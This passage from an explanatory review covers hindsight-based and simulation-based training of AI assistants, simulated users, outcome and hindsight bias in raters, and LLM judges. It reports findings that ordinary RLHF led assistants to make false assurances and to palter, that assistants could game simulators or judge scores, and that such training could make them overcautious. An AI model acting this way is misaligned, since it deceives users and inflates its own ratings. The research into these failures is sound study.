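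Training also made paltering, which misleads people with true statements, more harmful. The utility that customers lost when an answer contained it rose from 0.49 to 0.89, more than the loss associated with unverified claims. A fact-checker looking for false statements could pass such an answer, but a customer who received the wrong television would mark it down. These tests covered only ordinary training, so they describe the problem that hindsight is meant to solve but do not show that hindsight works. The dishwasher case suggests that some paltering would survive partial hindsight, because the customer never learns about the cheaper model.

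### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then had people use two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained with DPO on ordinary labels and the other on partial-hindsight labels. They recruited 200 Americans through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each participant used one assistant in one of ten marketplace scenarios, with ten participants for each combination of assistant and scenario.

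Participants saw a list of items and a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They could ask about the feature or the price over two rounds of conversation. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Afterward, buyers learned whether their item met the requirement, while participants who hadn't bought anything received no new information. Everyone rated the service again. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the item, and the researchers used these choices to calculate a regret rate.

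| Measure | Ordinary training | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two assistants received practically equal immediate ratings, and the difference appeared once participants knew what they had bought. A developer who had collected only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the assistant that served people better. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the RLHS assistant but had no significant correlation with it for the other assistant. This is good evidence that foresight ratings can miss a serious fault in an assistant, and that training on labels from simulated customers can reduce that fault for real customers.

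The study also casts some doubt on how well the simulated customers stand in for people. They had given the ordinarily trained Llama-2-7B about 4.9 out of 5 after DPO and the RLHS version about 3.7. People gave the corresponding versions of Llama-3-8B 3.74 and 3.69. The comparison is rough because the assistants differ, but it suggests that the language model simulating the customers rated false assurances more highly than people do. If so, training on labels from real people would have encouraged such assurances less, and the experiments overstate the harm done by ordinary RLHF.

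Because the researchers generated the assistants' replies in advance, participants could not ask a follow-up question or challenge a claim. The 100 people who used each assistant also saw replies from only ten scenarios. The small p-values, such as 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the difference in utility, show that other people given the same replies would probably respond the same way, but they are weaker evidence about other products and conversations.

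Some of the evidence doesn't depend on counting people. Across the ten scenarios, the rate of false statements fell from 80% with ordinary training to 0% with RLHS. If this means false statements in eight scenarios against none, two equally truthful assistants would show a difference that large and all in one direction less than 1% of the time.

Another gap is customers who buy nothing. An overcautious assistant might say it can't confirm a feature the item has, and the customer would leave without buying it. That customer scores 0, has nothing to return and never learns what they missed. Ratings based on hindsight about purchases alone therefore penalize false promises more reliably than missed opportunities, and training on them could make an assistant too hesitant.

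### Effects outside the shop

Liang and colleagues also tested whether the training changed the assistant's behaviour in unrelated tasks. On TruthfulQA, which asks a model to choose between a true answer and a common falsehood, they found that the harm from ordinary training and the benefit from RLHS both carried over. They report the same pattern on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up content, and on TrustLLM, which covers several kinds of trustworthiness.

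| Measure | Llama-3-8B | After ordinary training | After RLHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| TrustLLM, average accuracy on four tests of made-up content | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| TrustLLM, shift in answers when the user's preference changes (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
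| TrustLLM, refusals to reveal private email addresses | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

RLHS had the best result on every measure, but the reasons differ between benchmarks. On HaluEval's question-answering test, it beat ordinary training by 8 points, mostly because ordinary training had made the original model 7 points worse. On TrustLLM's tests of made-up content, it beat ordinary training by 7 points, 6 of which were an improvement on the original model. The effect on sycophancy was small, since answers still shifted with the user's preference almost as much as before.

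It is surprising that practice at selling televisions should affect privacy. Perhaps the assistant learned a general habit of admitting when it can't or shouldn't answer. The results fit that explanation but don't test it. The table also gives no margins of error for these scores.

### How far the evidence extends

As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication of RLHS. The closest evidence comes from a psychiatry study that used a different method. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) trained a language model on simulated first interviews with patients, and the model's improvements persisted when psychiatrists played the patients and graded the transcripts. The simulator correctly predicted the direction of the improvement in every clinical category but not its size, and it could not identify the scenarios in which one model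 outperformed another.

That pattern is encouraging for RLHS, which only needs the simulator to rank two responses correctly. It is also a reason to measure the benefits with real people, as Liang and colleagues did, because a simulator good enough for training may still give a misleading estimate of how much the training helped. The psychiatric model still missed some emergencies when patients hid an acute risk behind harmless complaints.

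The assistants in the RLHS experiments are small and date from 2023 and 2024. Liang and colleagues expect the method to improve as simulators become more capable. But assistants will also become more capable, and may get better at finding actions that the simulator overrates. The experiments can't show which effect would be larger because they include only weak assistants.

The experimenters also told participants that they needed 8K resolution, so what counted as a good purchase was clear from the start and hindsight could not change it. Real customers may discover that they can't see the difference between 8K and a lower resolution, and would rather have saved the money. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that people can value the same outcome differently, and propose adding models of individual users. Such a model would need to predict what a person will care about later, which is harder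 than checking an item against a requirement.

Outcomes in the marketplace are unusually easy to check. The customer finds out at once whether the television has the feature, and luck and other people's decisions have little effect on the result. The results of advice about whether to change careers may take years to appear, and there is no product description to base a simulation on. Liang and colleagues concede that a single simple query to a simulator may not capture long chains of cause and effect, and they suggest simulations that change in response to the user's actions. Later outcomes also depend more on chance, which exposes hindsight ratings to outcome bias.

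## Simulating later conversation turns and effects on other people

In the RLHS experiments, the relevant consequence was a purchase. The first consequence of a response is often the user's next message, such as an answer to a question, a correction or a request for a new draft. Responses can also affect people outside the conversation. Researchers have simulated both kinds of consequence, and have also trained models on real users' next messages.

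### Labelling a question by the answer it leads to

A clarifying question is hard to rate by itself. It contains no answer, so a rater who sees only that turn may prefer a complete response that guesses what the user meant. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, therefore let the conversation run for one more exchange before they label it:

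1. The assistant proposes several clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Simulated users, who each expect a different answer, reply to each clarifying question.
3. The assistant gives each of them a final answer.
4. Each question scores the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. The direct answer is the same for everyone, so it scores the share of users it happens to suit.
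5. The higher-scoring response in a pair becomes the preferred one, and a tie goes to the direct answer. The researchers then train the assistant on these labels with DPO.

Suppose ten customers ask a bank's assistant, "What does it cost to pay off my loan early?" Six mean a mortgage, which has a fee of 2% of the balance. Three mean a car loan, which has a $150 fee, and one means a personal loan, which has no fee. When the assistant doesn't know which loan a customer has, it guesses the most common one it hasn't ruled out.

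| First response | Customers who get the right answer |
|---|---|
| "The fee is 2% of the balance." | 6 of 10 |
| "Would you like a short or a detailed answer?" | 6 of 10 |
| "Is it a mortgage?" | 9 of 10 |
| "Is it a mortgage, a car loan or a personal loan?" | 10 of 10 |

The question about length scores the same as the direct answer, and ties go to the direct answer. The two questions about the loan score higher. If all ten customers had mortgages, every response would score the same and the direct answer would win. But if nine had mortgages, the last question would still win, and nine people would have to answer it for the sake of one. A developer could avoid this by subtracting points for the extra turn. With a penalty of 20 percentage points, asking would win only if fewer than eight of the ten customers had the same kind of loan.

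Zhang and colleagues tested the method on short factual questions that people had typed into Google. A specially trained model simulated the users during training, and GPT-4 simulated them in the tests, partly so that the assistant couldn't do well just by adapting to one simulator. The scores below are F1, which is highest when a system gives all the expected answers and no others.

| Assistant | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
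|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, no preference labels | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, labels from one turn | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, labels from the final answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Labels based on the final answer gained 4 to 6 points over labels based on one turn. However, the comparison favours the final-answer labels because they used the expected answers, while the one-turn labels came from a general-purpose reward model without access to those answers.

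Scores rose even on questions with only one meaning, from 25.4 with direct answers to 38.3 for Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer in general. Another possibility is that the simulated users gave hints, since they knew the expected answer, unlike most real users. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but a user who knows that the answer is 1966 can still say "the 1960s" when the assistant asks which decade they mean.

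A version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask scored 24.3. Its choices matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It was better at predicting when its direct answer would be enough (61.9% against 55.4%), so it may have learned more about when it could answer directly than about ambiguity.

### Rewarding a response for the conversation that follows

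Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, extend this approach to longer conversations and to tasks such as writing and programming. They define the multiturn-aware reward (MR) of a response m, given the conversation so far h and the user's goal g, as

MR(m | h, g) = E[R*(h, m, future | g)]

The average is over the ways the conversation might continue. GPT-4o-mini plays the user, and the researchers average over three sampled futures of up to two further turns. They score each conversation with

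R* = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's score

The task score compares the final document, program or solution with a reference. The middle term is a penalty for long conversations, capped at 1. The judge is another language model that rates, from 0 to 1, qualities such as how interactive the assistant was.

Suppose a user asks for a program without saying how it should handle errors, and λ is 0.0005, the value Wu and colleagues used for code. The assistant can write the program at once or ask about errors first:

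| | Writes at once | Asks first |
|---|---|---|
| Futures that end in working code | 1 of 3 (0.33) | 2 of 3 (0.67) |
| Average length | 1,600 tokens (−0.80) | 1,200 tokens (−0.60) |
| Judge's score | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Multiturn-aware reward | −0.07 | 0.87 |

In this invented case, asking first scores 0.93 higher. The judge's score contributes 0.40 of that difference and working code only 0.33, so training could favour questions for their own sake.

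The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on these rewards and tested it with simulated users. They compared it with the original model and with the original model instructed to ask questions.

| Measure | Original | Told to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of document to target article (BLEU, out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that pass their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
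| Interactivity when writing documents (out of 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the best alternative, with absolute gains of 1.8 to 4 points. Interactivity rose far more, but training had rewarded it directly.

The benefits also appeared with real people. On the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, 201 participants each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Participants using CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those using the original model and spent 10.4% less time. They rated 56.9% of their own documents at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39.3% for the original model. These are foresight ratings because participants gave them before anyone else had read the documents.

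Some participants complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. On a separate benchmark of questions about short stories, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model. But it also asked on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

Sampling futures adds computation to each label. The training set for writing documents contained 2,303 turns, each with at least two candidate responses. Sampling three futures per response required at least 13,800 simulated continuations, each with its own messages and scores. Looking further ahead generally gave better results, but the researchers chose two turns to limit the cost. They don't report how much money or computing time the simulations took. They paid human participants $10 per conversation, so sampling this many futures with people would be impractical.

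### Projecting the effects on society

Both methods judge a response by what happens to the person who asked. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also considers the effects on other people. In one of its examples, an engineer asks for software that detects an emissions test and adjusts a car's engine during the test. The assistant's first response explains how to build it.

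A language model then lists events that could follow if the engineer took the advice, such as an investigation by regulators, and events that could follow from those. It rates each event's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high, and estimates whether the event would occur within days, months or years. The search stops at a set depth or when all the new events are unlikely. If each event leads to three more, four levels contain 120 events.

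The system keeps the events that rank highest on likelihood and severity, and identifies groups of people those events would affect. The model describes each group's likely concerns, and the assistant uses these descriptions to revise its response. In the emissions example, the revised response advises against the plan and explains the consequences. Running a search for every request is slow, so the researchers also started from 12,000 prompts and used DPO to train an assistant to prefer the revised responses.

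They measured success mainly by asking GPT-4o which of two responses was better, on 100 prompts from each of three safety benchmarks. The main assistant was Wizard-Vicuna-Uncensored, a model built to refuse very little. GPT-4o preferred its revised responses in 92%, 76% and 54% of comparisons with a method in which several copies of a model debate the answer. The 54% was on the benchmark where harmful requests are hidden inside long stories. The DPO-trained assistant had a smaller advantage, and 61% of its comparisons with one rival method on one benchmark were ties.

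The researchers also wrote a test of 100 prompts that look harmless but could lead to harm. Their method improved accuracy at recognising the harmful ones by more than 20%. However, before the human annotators decided on the right answers, they read possible consequences that a language model had drafted for each prompt. A high score therefore partly reflects agreement with the kind of reasoning that the method produces.

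None of these results shows that the predicted events would happen. Of the errors Sun and colleagues found in the projections, 71.6% were causal, meaning one event did not plausibly lead to the next. The emissions example comes closest to a check against reality, because it copies the Volkswagen scandal with the names removed. But the model's training data almost certainly included accounts of that scandal, so the model may have reproduced the outcome instead of predicting it.

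These labels also measure something other than the user's informed interest. The engineer might welcome the warning, since the plan could lead to legal action against the company. But if all the harm fell on people who breathe the exhaust, an engineer who knew this could still want the software. In that case, marking down the response that helps build it protects those people rather than correcting a mistake about the engineer's interests.

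### What real users write next

Developers of widely used assistants already have records of how millions of conversations continued. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model on such records without preference labels or a reward model. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and demands a yes or no. The assistant says yes but adds a few more words, and the user complains.

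The method shows the model the user's complaint along with the original request, and recalculates how likely each word of its response would have been. For each token, the training signal is

A = ln(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

If the complaint lowers the probability of the first unwanted token from 0.60 to 0.06, the signal is ln(0.1), or −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. If the probability of "yes" rises from 0.80 to 0.88, the signal is +0.10. This signal can therefore penalise the superfluous words without penalising the correct one, whereas a rater's vote applies to the whole response.

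The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT models. The conversations came from the roughly 3% of WildChat that an earlier project had selected for signs of feedback. The model's score on AlpacaEval, which compares responses to general requests, rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and its score on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9 to 85.0. When they trained it on randomly chosen conversations instead, the scores were 50.7 and 84.5, and performance on difficult mathematics and coding prompts fell slightly.

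A follow-up can reveal that the assistant misunderstood a request, ignored an instruction or used the wrong tone. It can also contain a real outcome, as when a user runs a program and pastes in the error message. But it can't reveal an error the user hasn't noticed. Suppose a borrower reads the confident yes about repaying a loan early, thanks the assistant and asks for a recipe. The early repayment fee appears on a bank statement weeks later. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that unrelated follow-ups produce a signal that is close to zero or occasionally weakly positive, so training would not correct the bad advice and might slightly reinforce it.

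Users who leave without replying provide no signal, so the researchers had to drop the roughly 6,000 of 20,000 selected conversations that had no follow-up. Some of those users may have been satisfied, and others may have given up. The researchers also warn that follow-ups can encourage evasive or misleading responses, especially if users like being flattered.

Real follow-ups also exist only for the response the user received. They show what the borrower wrote after the confident yes, but not what the same borrower would have written after a warning. A simulator can try both responses from the same starting point and add a fee that the user doesn't know about. But the developer then has to trust that the simulated user reacts as a real one would.

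### Simulated users who are too helpful

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how far simulated users differ from people. They recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 customer-service tasks, and compared them with 31 language-model simulators in the same tasks. An index out of 100 combines similarity in behaviour, in task success and in ratings of the assistant. For each behaviour, similarity is

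100 × 2 × (smaller rate) / (sum of the two rates)

If people expressed frustration in 20% of messages and a simulator did so in 5%, the similarity would be 100 × 10 / 25, or 40. The best simulator scored 76.0 on the whole index, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Simulated customers were too polite and too alike. They volunteered all their information at the start, and when the assistant made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas real people pushed back. Their overall ratings of the assistant were also too high, by 18% of the scale for GPT-5.1.

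Other studies also found differences between simulated and real users. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users write longer messages with fewer grammatical errors, are satisfied more easily and give much more positive feedback than real users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap between their behaviour and the range of real user behaviour. Combining simulators with different habits was a first step towards closing it.

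These differences can reverse a preference label. In the bank example, the direct answer suits 60% of customers, and the best clarifying question suits everyone who replies to it. If 95% of simulated customers reply, asking scores 95% and is preferred. If half of real customers close the chat instead, asking scores 50% and the direct answer should be preferred. Training on the simulator's labels would then make the assistant ask more often, which would raise its measured reward while serving real customers worse.

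An assistant can also learn to exploit what the simulator knows. In CollabLLM's writing task, the simulated user could see the finished article it was supposed to want, so asking it what the second paragraph should say would work very well. The same question may not work with a real user who came to the assistant because they didn't know what to write.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that this kind of mismatch matters. They trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulator. When the simulator was a language model told to play a user, the assistant's reward rose during training, but 283 people preferred it to the original only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. When the simulator was fine-tuned on messages from real WildChat users, the figure was 58.1%.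 On a separate benchmark, using a larger simulator clearly improved the assistant only if the simulator was fine-tuned.

Fine-tuning on real messages doesn't fully solve the problem, however. UserLM-8B, a simulator trained in much the same way, scored 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, below most general-purpose models in their main results. UserLM-8B may suit open-ended chat better than customer service, or the index may give weight to differences that matter little in training. Either way, a developer can't assume that a simulator that did well in one use will do well in another.

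Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, also found that simulators fall back on generic behaviour when given sparse descriptions of a user. They had models describe users from real conversations, then had a simulator re-enact those conversations. On a scale from 1 to 10, the re-enactments scored 3.90 with descriptions by GPT-5.5 and 4.95 with descriptions by a much smaller model trained for the task. Much of this improvement disappeared when the description came from a different conversation with the same person, which is closer to the situation of a developer predicting how someone will react to new advice.

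Most of these measurements cover how users write and respond within a conversation, but a label for the loan question also depends on what the borrower believes and does afterwards. A simulated borrower could make realistic spelling mistakes and still check the contract for a fee that most real borrowers would miss.

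## Errors that come from judging by outcomes

A borrower who repays a loan early and incurs a $500 fee will probably think badly of the assistant that recommended it. But whether the advice was bad depends on how likely the fee was, and a single outcome is little evidence of that. Hindsight ratings are therefore prone to two errors that psychologists have studied for decades. Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable than it was. Outcome bias makes a decision seem better or worse because of luck, even to someone who knows the odds.

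### Hindsight bias

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and listed four possible results. Some students did not learn how the war ended. Four other groups each read a different result, presented as the true one. All the students then estimated how likely each result had been, given the facts in the passage.

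Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Learning a result raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. It also changed which facts seemed relevant. For example, students who had read that the British won gave more weight to the caution that British officers learned from early defeats.

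Telling students to ignore the result hardly helped. Their answers still shifted by an average of 9.2 points when Fischhoff asked them to respond as if they didn't know what had happened, and by 8.7 when he asked them to guess the answers of other students who didn't know. A rater who has seen the fee faces much the same task when judging whether the advice was reasonable at the time.

Replications have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the experiment on ignoring the result with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. Blank and colleagues, in a 2026 study of scientific posters that Rubin quotes on his blog, conclude that researchers have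 overestimated how general the bias is. However, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that later studies found the bias in many real settings, and that warning people about it has no discernible effect.

A developer can't assume the bias has a particular size, but can measure it by asking some raters to estimate the probability of a fee before they see the outcome and others to estimate it afterwards. Asking the same raters to recall their earlier estimates would work less well. In a study Fischhoff describes, people predicted events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened.

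### Outcome bias

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told participants the odds to separate outcome bias from hindsight bias. Twenty American undergraduates rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a bypass operation would relieve a man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. Participants rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Seven of the eight participants questioned afterwards said that outcomes should not count, but their ratings also showed the bias.

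Another experiment used bets, where participants had less reason to suspect that the decision-maker knew something they didn't. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated a man who took a guaranteed $200 over an 80% chance of $300. They rated him 15.1 if he then learned that he would have lost the bet, and 9.3 if he would have won. Raters therefore also respond to luck on the rejected option, which is a risk for oracle hindsight, where the rater sees how the alternatives would have turned out.

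Outcome bias can even lead people to reward the worse decision. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let another student choose between two decks of cards for them, where a red card won $20. One deck was ordinary and the other had an unknown mix of colours. In one version, the other student drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made sense after a black card but not after a red one, which suggested that the unknown deck had more red cards than black. Yet when both cards were red, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose and one became less willing. When both were black, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

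Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The decision scored 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. Most participants said the outcome should count. The 44 who said it shouldn't still gave 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. The study used a single scenario. No group rated the decision without an ending, so the study can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

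Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is fair evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A rater who doesn't know how common repayment fees are also learns something from seeing one. Judging by outcomes is an error when the rater gives the result more weight than it deserves as evidence.

If raters give numerical scores, good and bad luck can cancel out over many labels. Suppose every rater scores a piece of advice halfway between its true average value and the value of the outcome they saw. Lucky cases then score too high and unlucky ones too low, but the average over many cases is correct. Luck does not cancel out this way when raters vote, even if they have no bias.

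### Why a usual gain can outvote a rare disaster

Suppose response A leads to an outcome worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Its average value is 0.9 − 2.0, or −1.1. Response B always leads to 0, so B is better on average. Raters see one simulated outcome for each response and vote by the logistic rule:

P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × σ(1) + 0.1 × σ(−20) = 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.000 = 0.658

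A wins about 66% of the votes, so the reward model gives it a lead of ln(0.658 / 0.342), or 0.65. Raters who judged A by its true average would prefer it only 25% of the time, so this ranking is wrong, and collecting more labels only makes it more certain.

This happens because a rater who sees a disaster can only vote against A once. If the rare loss were 2,000 instead of 20, A would still win 66% of the votes. If it were only 3, A would be better on average and would still win 66%. The vote share therefore depends mainly on how often A does better than B, and hardly at all on how much worse A is when it fails.

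Less consistent raters would rank this pair correctly. If the slope of the logistic rule were below about 0.22 instead of 1, B would win. A lower slope makes the logistic curve nearly straight over these differences in value, and averaging along a straight line preserves the ranking of the averages.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when votes depend on something the reward model can't see, called hidden context, a model fitted to those votes ranks each response by its Borda count, the average probability that it beats the alternatives. The paper assumes that raters always choose the better option in their context, so if A is better than B in 90% of contexts, A would win 90% of the time.

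The rater's identity can also be hidden context. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant advises college applicants, and most of its users come from high-income families. Those users prefer other content to information about a grant for low-income students, so RLHF trains the assistant to mention the grant less. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

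The problem mostly didn't arise in the RLHS shop, because a television either had the required feature or didn't. Financial and medical advice often leads to a small benefit in most cases and a large loss in rare ones. Advice to buy insurance or back up a computer has the opposite pattern, with a small loss in most cases and a large benefit in rare ones. If the signs of A's values were reversed, A would be worth +1.1 on average but would win only 34% of the votes against doing nothing.

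### Remedies and their costs

The developer can change what raters see or what they are asked. For the same two responses, the results would be:

| What raters do | Result for A (B is always worth 0) |
|---|---|
| Vote after one outcome for each response | 66% of votes |
| Vote on the average of four outcomes | 48% of votes |
| Vote on the average of ten outcomes | 36% of votes |
| Vote on a full summary of outcomes and probabilities | 25% of votes |
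| Vote after one outcome each, in the same circumstances | 66% of votes |
| Give a number after one outcome, which the developer averages | −1.1 |
| The same, on a scale that stops at −5 | +0.4 |
| Vote on whether the advice was sound, half swayed by the outcome | 44% of votes |

Four outcomes per response are enough to put B ahead here, but raters would need to see far more if the large loss were rarer. If A had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 2,000, for example, they would need to see nearly 400. Nobody can read that many, so it is more practical to show raters a summary such as "nine in ten people gain 1, and one in ten lose 20".

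A summary is only as good as the simulator's probabilities, and raters may not weigh those probabilities consistently. Baron and Hershey's participants judged a man who chose a 20% chance of $300 over a 25% chance of $200 more favourably than one who chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. In both cases the chance of winning $300 is four-fifths the chance of winning $200, so someone who weighs outcomes by their probability should favour the same amount both times.

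Showing both responses in the same circumstances helps when luck affects both, but it doesn't help with A and B, because B's outcome never varies. In the earlier loan example, 30% of contracts carried a fee. The confident yes led to a gain of $300 or a loss of $200, and the warning led to a gain of $300 or nothing. Suppose raters always pick the larger amount and toss a coin for ties. If the simulator draws a separate contract for each response, the confident yes wins 45.5% of the votes, partly because it sometimes gets a contract without a fee when the warning doesn't. If both responses get the same contract, it wins 35%. With this clearer margin, the developer needs fewer labels, but the simulator must run both responses from an identical starting point.

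Numerical ratings are the most direct solution. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a reward model to numbers by least squares recovers the average value, even when the numbers depend on hidden context. But the averages are noisy. A's outcomes have a standard deviation of 6.3, so it takes about 130 ratings before the average is likely to be clearly below zero. The scale must also extend low enough to record disasters. On a scale that stops at −5, A's average is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, and A again looks better than B. Only a scale that extends below −9 ranks them correctly. This is a reason to doubt five-point satisfaction scores for advice with rare, severe consequences.

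Money has no such lower limit. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, released 25,000 judgements in which people put a price on the quality of responses. They prove that no method based only on comparisons can systematically find the model people would most prefer, because a comparison doesn't show whether fixing an error on one question matters more than improving style on another. Adding the prices to training improved results on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard. These tests did not involve outcomes that depend on luck, and prices have the further problem that a rich rater can offer more than a poor one for the same benefit.

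The remaining remedy is to ask raters whether the advice was sound given what was known at the time. This can work even with a fair amount of outcome bias. Raters who place A's value halfway between its true average and the outcome they saw would still prefer B. They would switch to A only if they moved more than 63% of the way to the outcome. But this calculation assumes that they know A's true average. If they must judge from memory or intuition how foreseeable the loss was, hindsight bias can distort their estimate.

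It seems better to use simulated outcomes to estimate probabilities, and to show raters those probabilities rather than any single outcome. This loses some of the vividness that made hindsight attractive, and the developer has to decide whose knowledge the probabilities should reflect. For example, an assistant that never asked to see a user's contract did not know about a fee in it, but a rater might reasonably think it should have asked.

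### Outcomes that change the rater

All these remedies assume that the rater's standards stay fixed, but living with an outcome can change what a person thinks of it. A borrower who has paid the fee may say that being free of debt was worth it. They may have discovered something about what they value, or they may be justifying a choice they can't undo. Baron and Hershey tested only judgements of other people's decisions, but they cite earlier experiments in which unforeseeable consequences changed how much people said they had enjoyed a task they had agreed to do.

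People may also get used to a bad result. If those who suffered A's loss rated it −20 at first but only −5 a year later, A's average would rise from −1.1 to +0.4, and even numerical ratings would favour A. An assistant trained on the later ratings would learn to give advice whose harm people get used to. Early ratings, however, can exaggerate a disappointment that soon passes.

Asking raters at several dates shows whether their ratings change, but not which rating is right. A comparison group can help. If borrowers who repaid early and borrowers who kept the loan both say they are glad of their choice, part of their satisfaction probably comes from having made the choice. A developer could also ask people in advance how they would rate each outcome, then investigate the cases where they later change their minds. Simulated raters don't avoid this problem, because a language model trained on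 people's accounts of their own lives may reproduce the ways they justify their choices.

### Effects that arrive too late

Some consequences come after the simulation stops. Suppose a model advises a borrower to empty their savings to repay a loan, and a year later the borrower has to take out another at a higher rate to replace a broken boiler. The advice looks good in every six-month simulation, and sampling more of them doesn't help, because they all end before the boiler breaks. The same cut-off penalises advice whose drawbacks come before its benefits, such as retraining for a new job.

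The bound that Liang and colleagues prove for stopping the simulation early does not help much here, because it is small only when later rewards are heavily discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9 per week, a loss of 20 after a year counts as 0.08, which a borrower who cares about next year's finances would not accept. With a factor of 0.999, the loss would count as 19, but the simulation would have to run for years before the bound became small.

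Another option that takes less work is to score the user's position when the simulation stops, for instance by subtracting points if they have no savings left. The rater or model that sets this score has to predict what having no savings will lead to, and hindsight was supposed to replace this kind of prediction. The prediction may still be easier, since the score depends on the user's bank balance and not on how confident the assistant sounded.

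## Language models as stand-ins for a fully informed rater

Specialists are expensive, and simulating outcomes takes a lot of computing. It is much cheaper to have a large language model rate or compare responses in place of a person. Researchers call such a model an LLM judge. A developer can put a borrower's whole contract into the judge's prompt and get a verdict in seconds. But the judge learned what good answers look like partly from ordinary labels, so even with the extra information, it may not reach the same verdicts as an informed person.

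### Four ways to inform a judge

A developer can inform a judge in four ways, and can combine them. In the loan example, each would add something different:

| What the developer supplies | What it adds | What still depends on the judge's training |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden facts or a reference answer | The fee clause in the borrower's contract | Whether the fact outweighs what the model already believes |
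| Search and code tools | Typical fees, and a calculation of the interest saved | Which claims to check, and whether a source supports them |
| Criteria written by experts | A list of what a good answer must mention | Whether a response meets each criterion |
| An instruction to answer as a wise or fully informed person would | A different standard, but no facts | What such a person would know and want |

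### Facts that contradict the judge's beliefs

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) tested whether judges use the facts they receive. Normally, a judge sees a question, a response and a reference answer, and decides whether the response agrees with the reference. The researchers replaced the correct reference with a wrong one, then showed each judge one response that matched the original reference and another that matched the replacement. A judge that follows its instructions should reject the first and accept the second.

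On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the reference answers were replaced with random answers of the same type. A judge that ignored the reference would have scored 0%, because it would have accepted the original answer and rejected the replacement. A judge that rejected everything would have scored 50%. Accuracy fell most on responses that matched the replacement, so GPT-4o probably came close to rejecting everything, with the new reference leading it to reject the original answer but not to accept the replacement.

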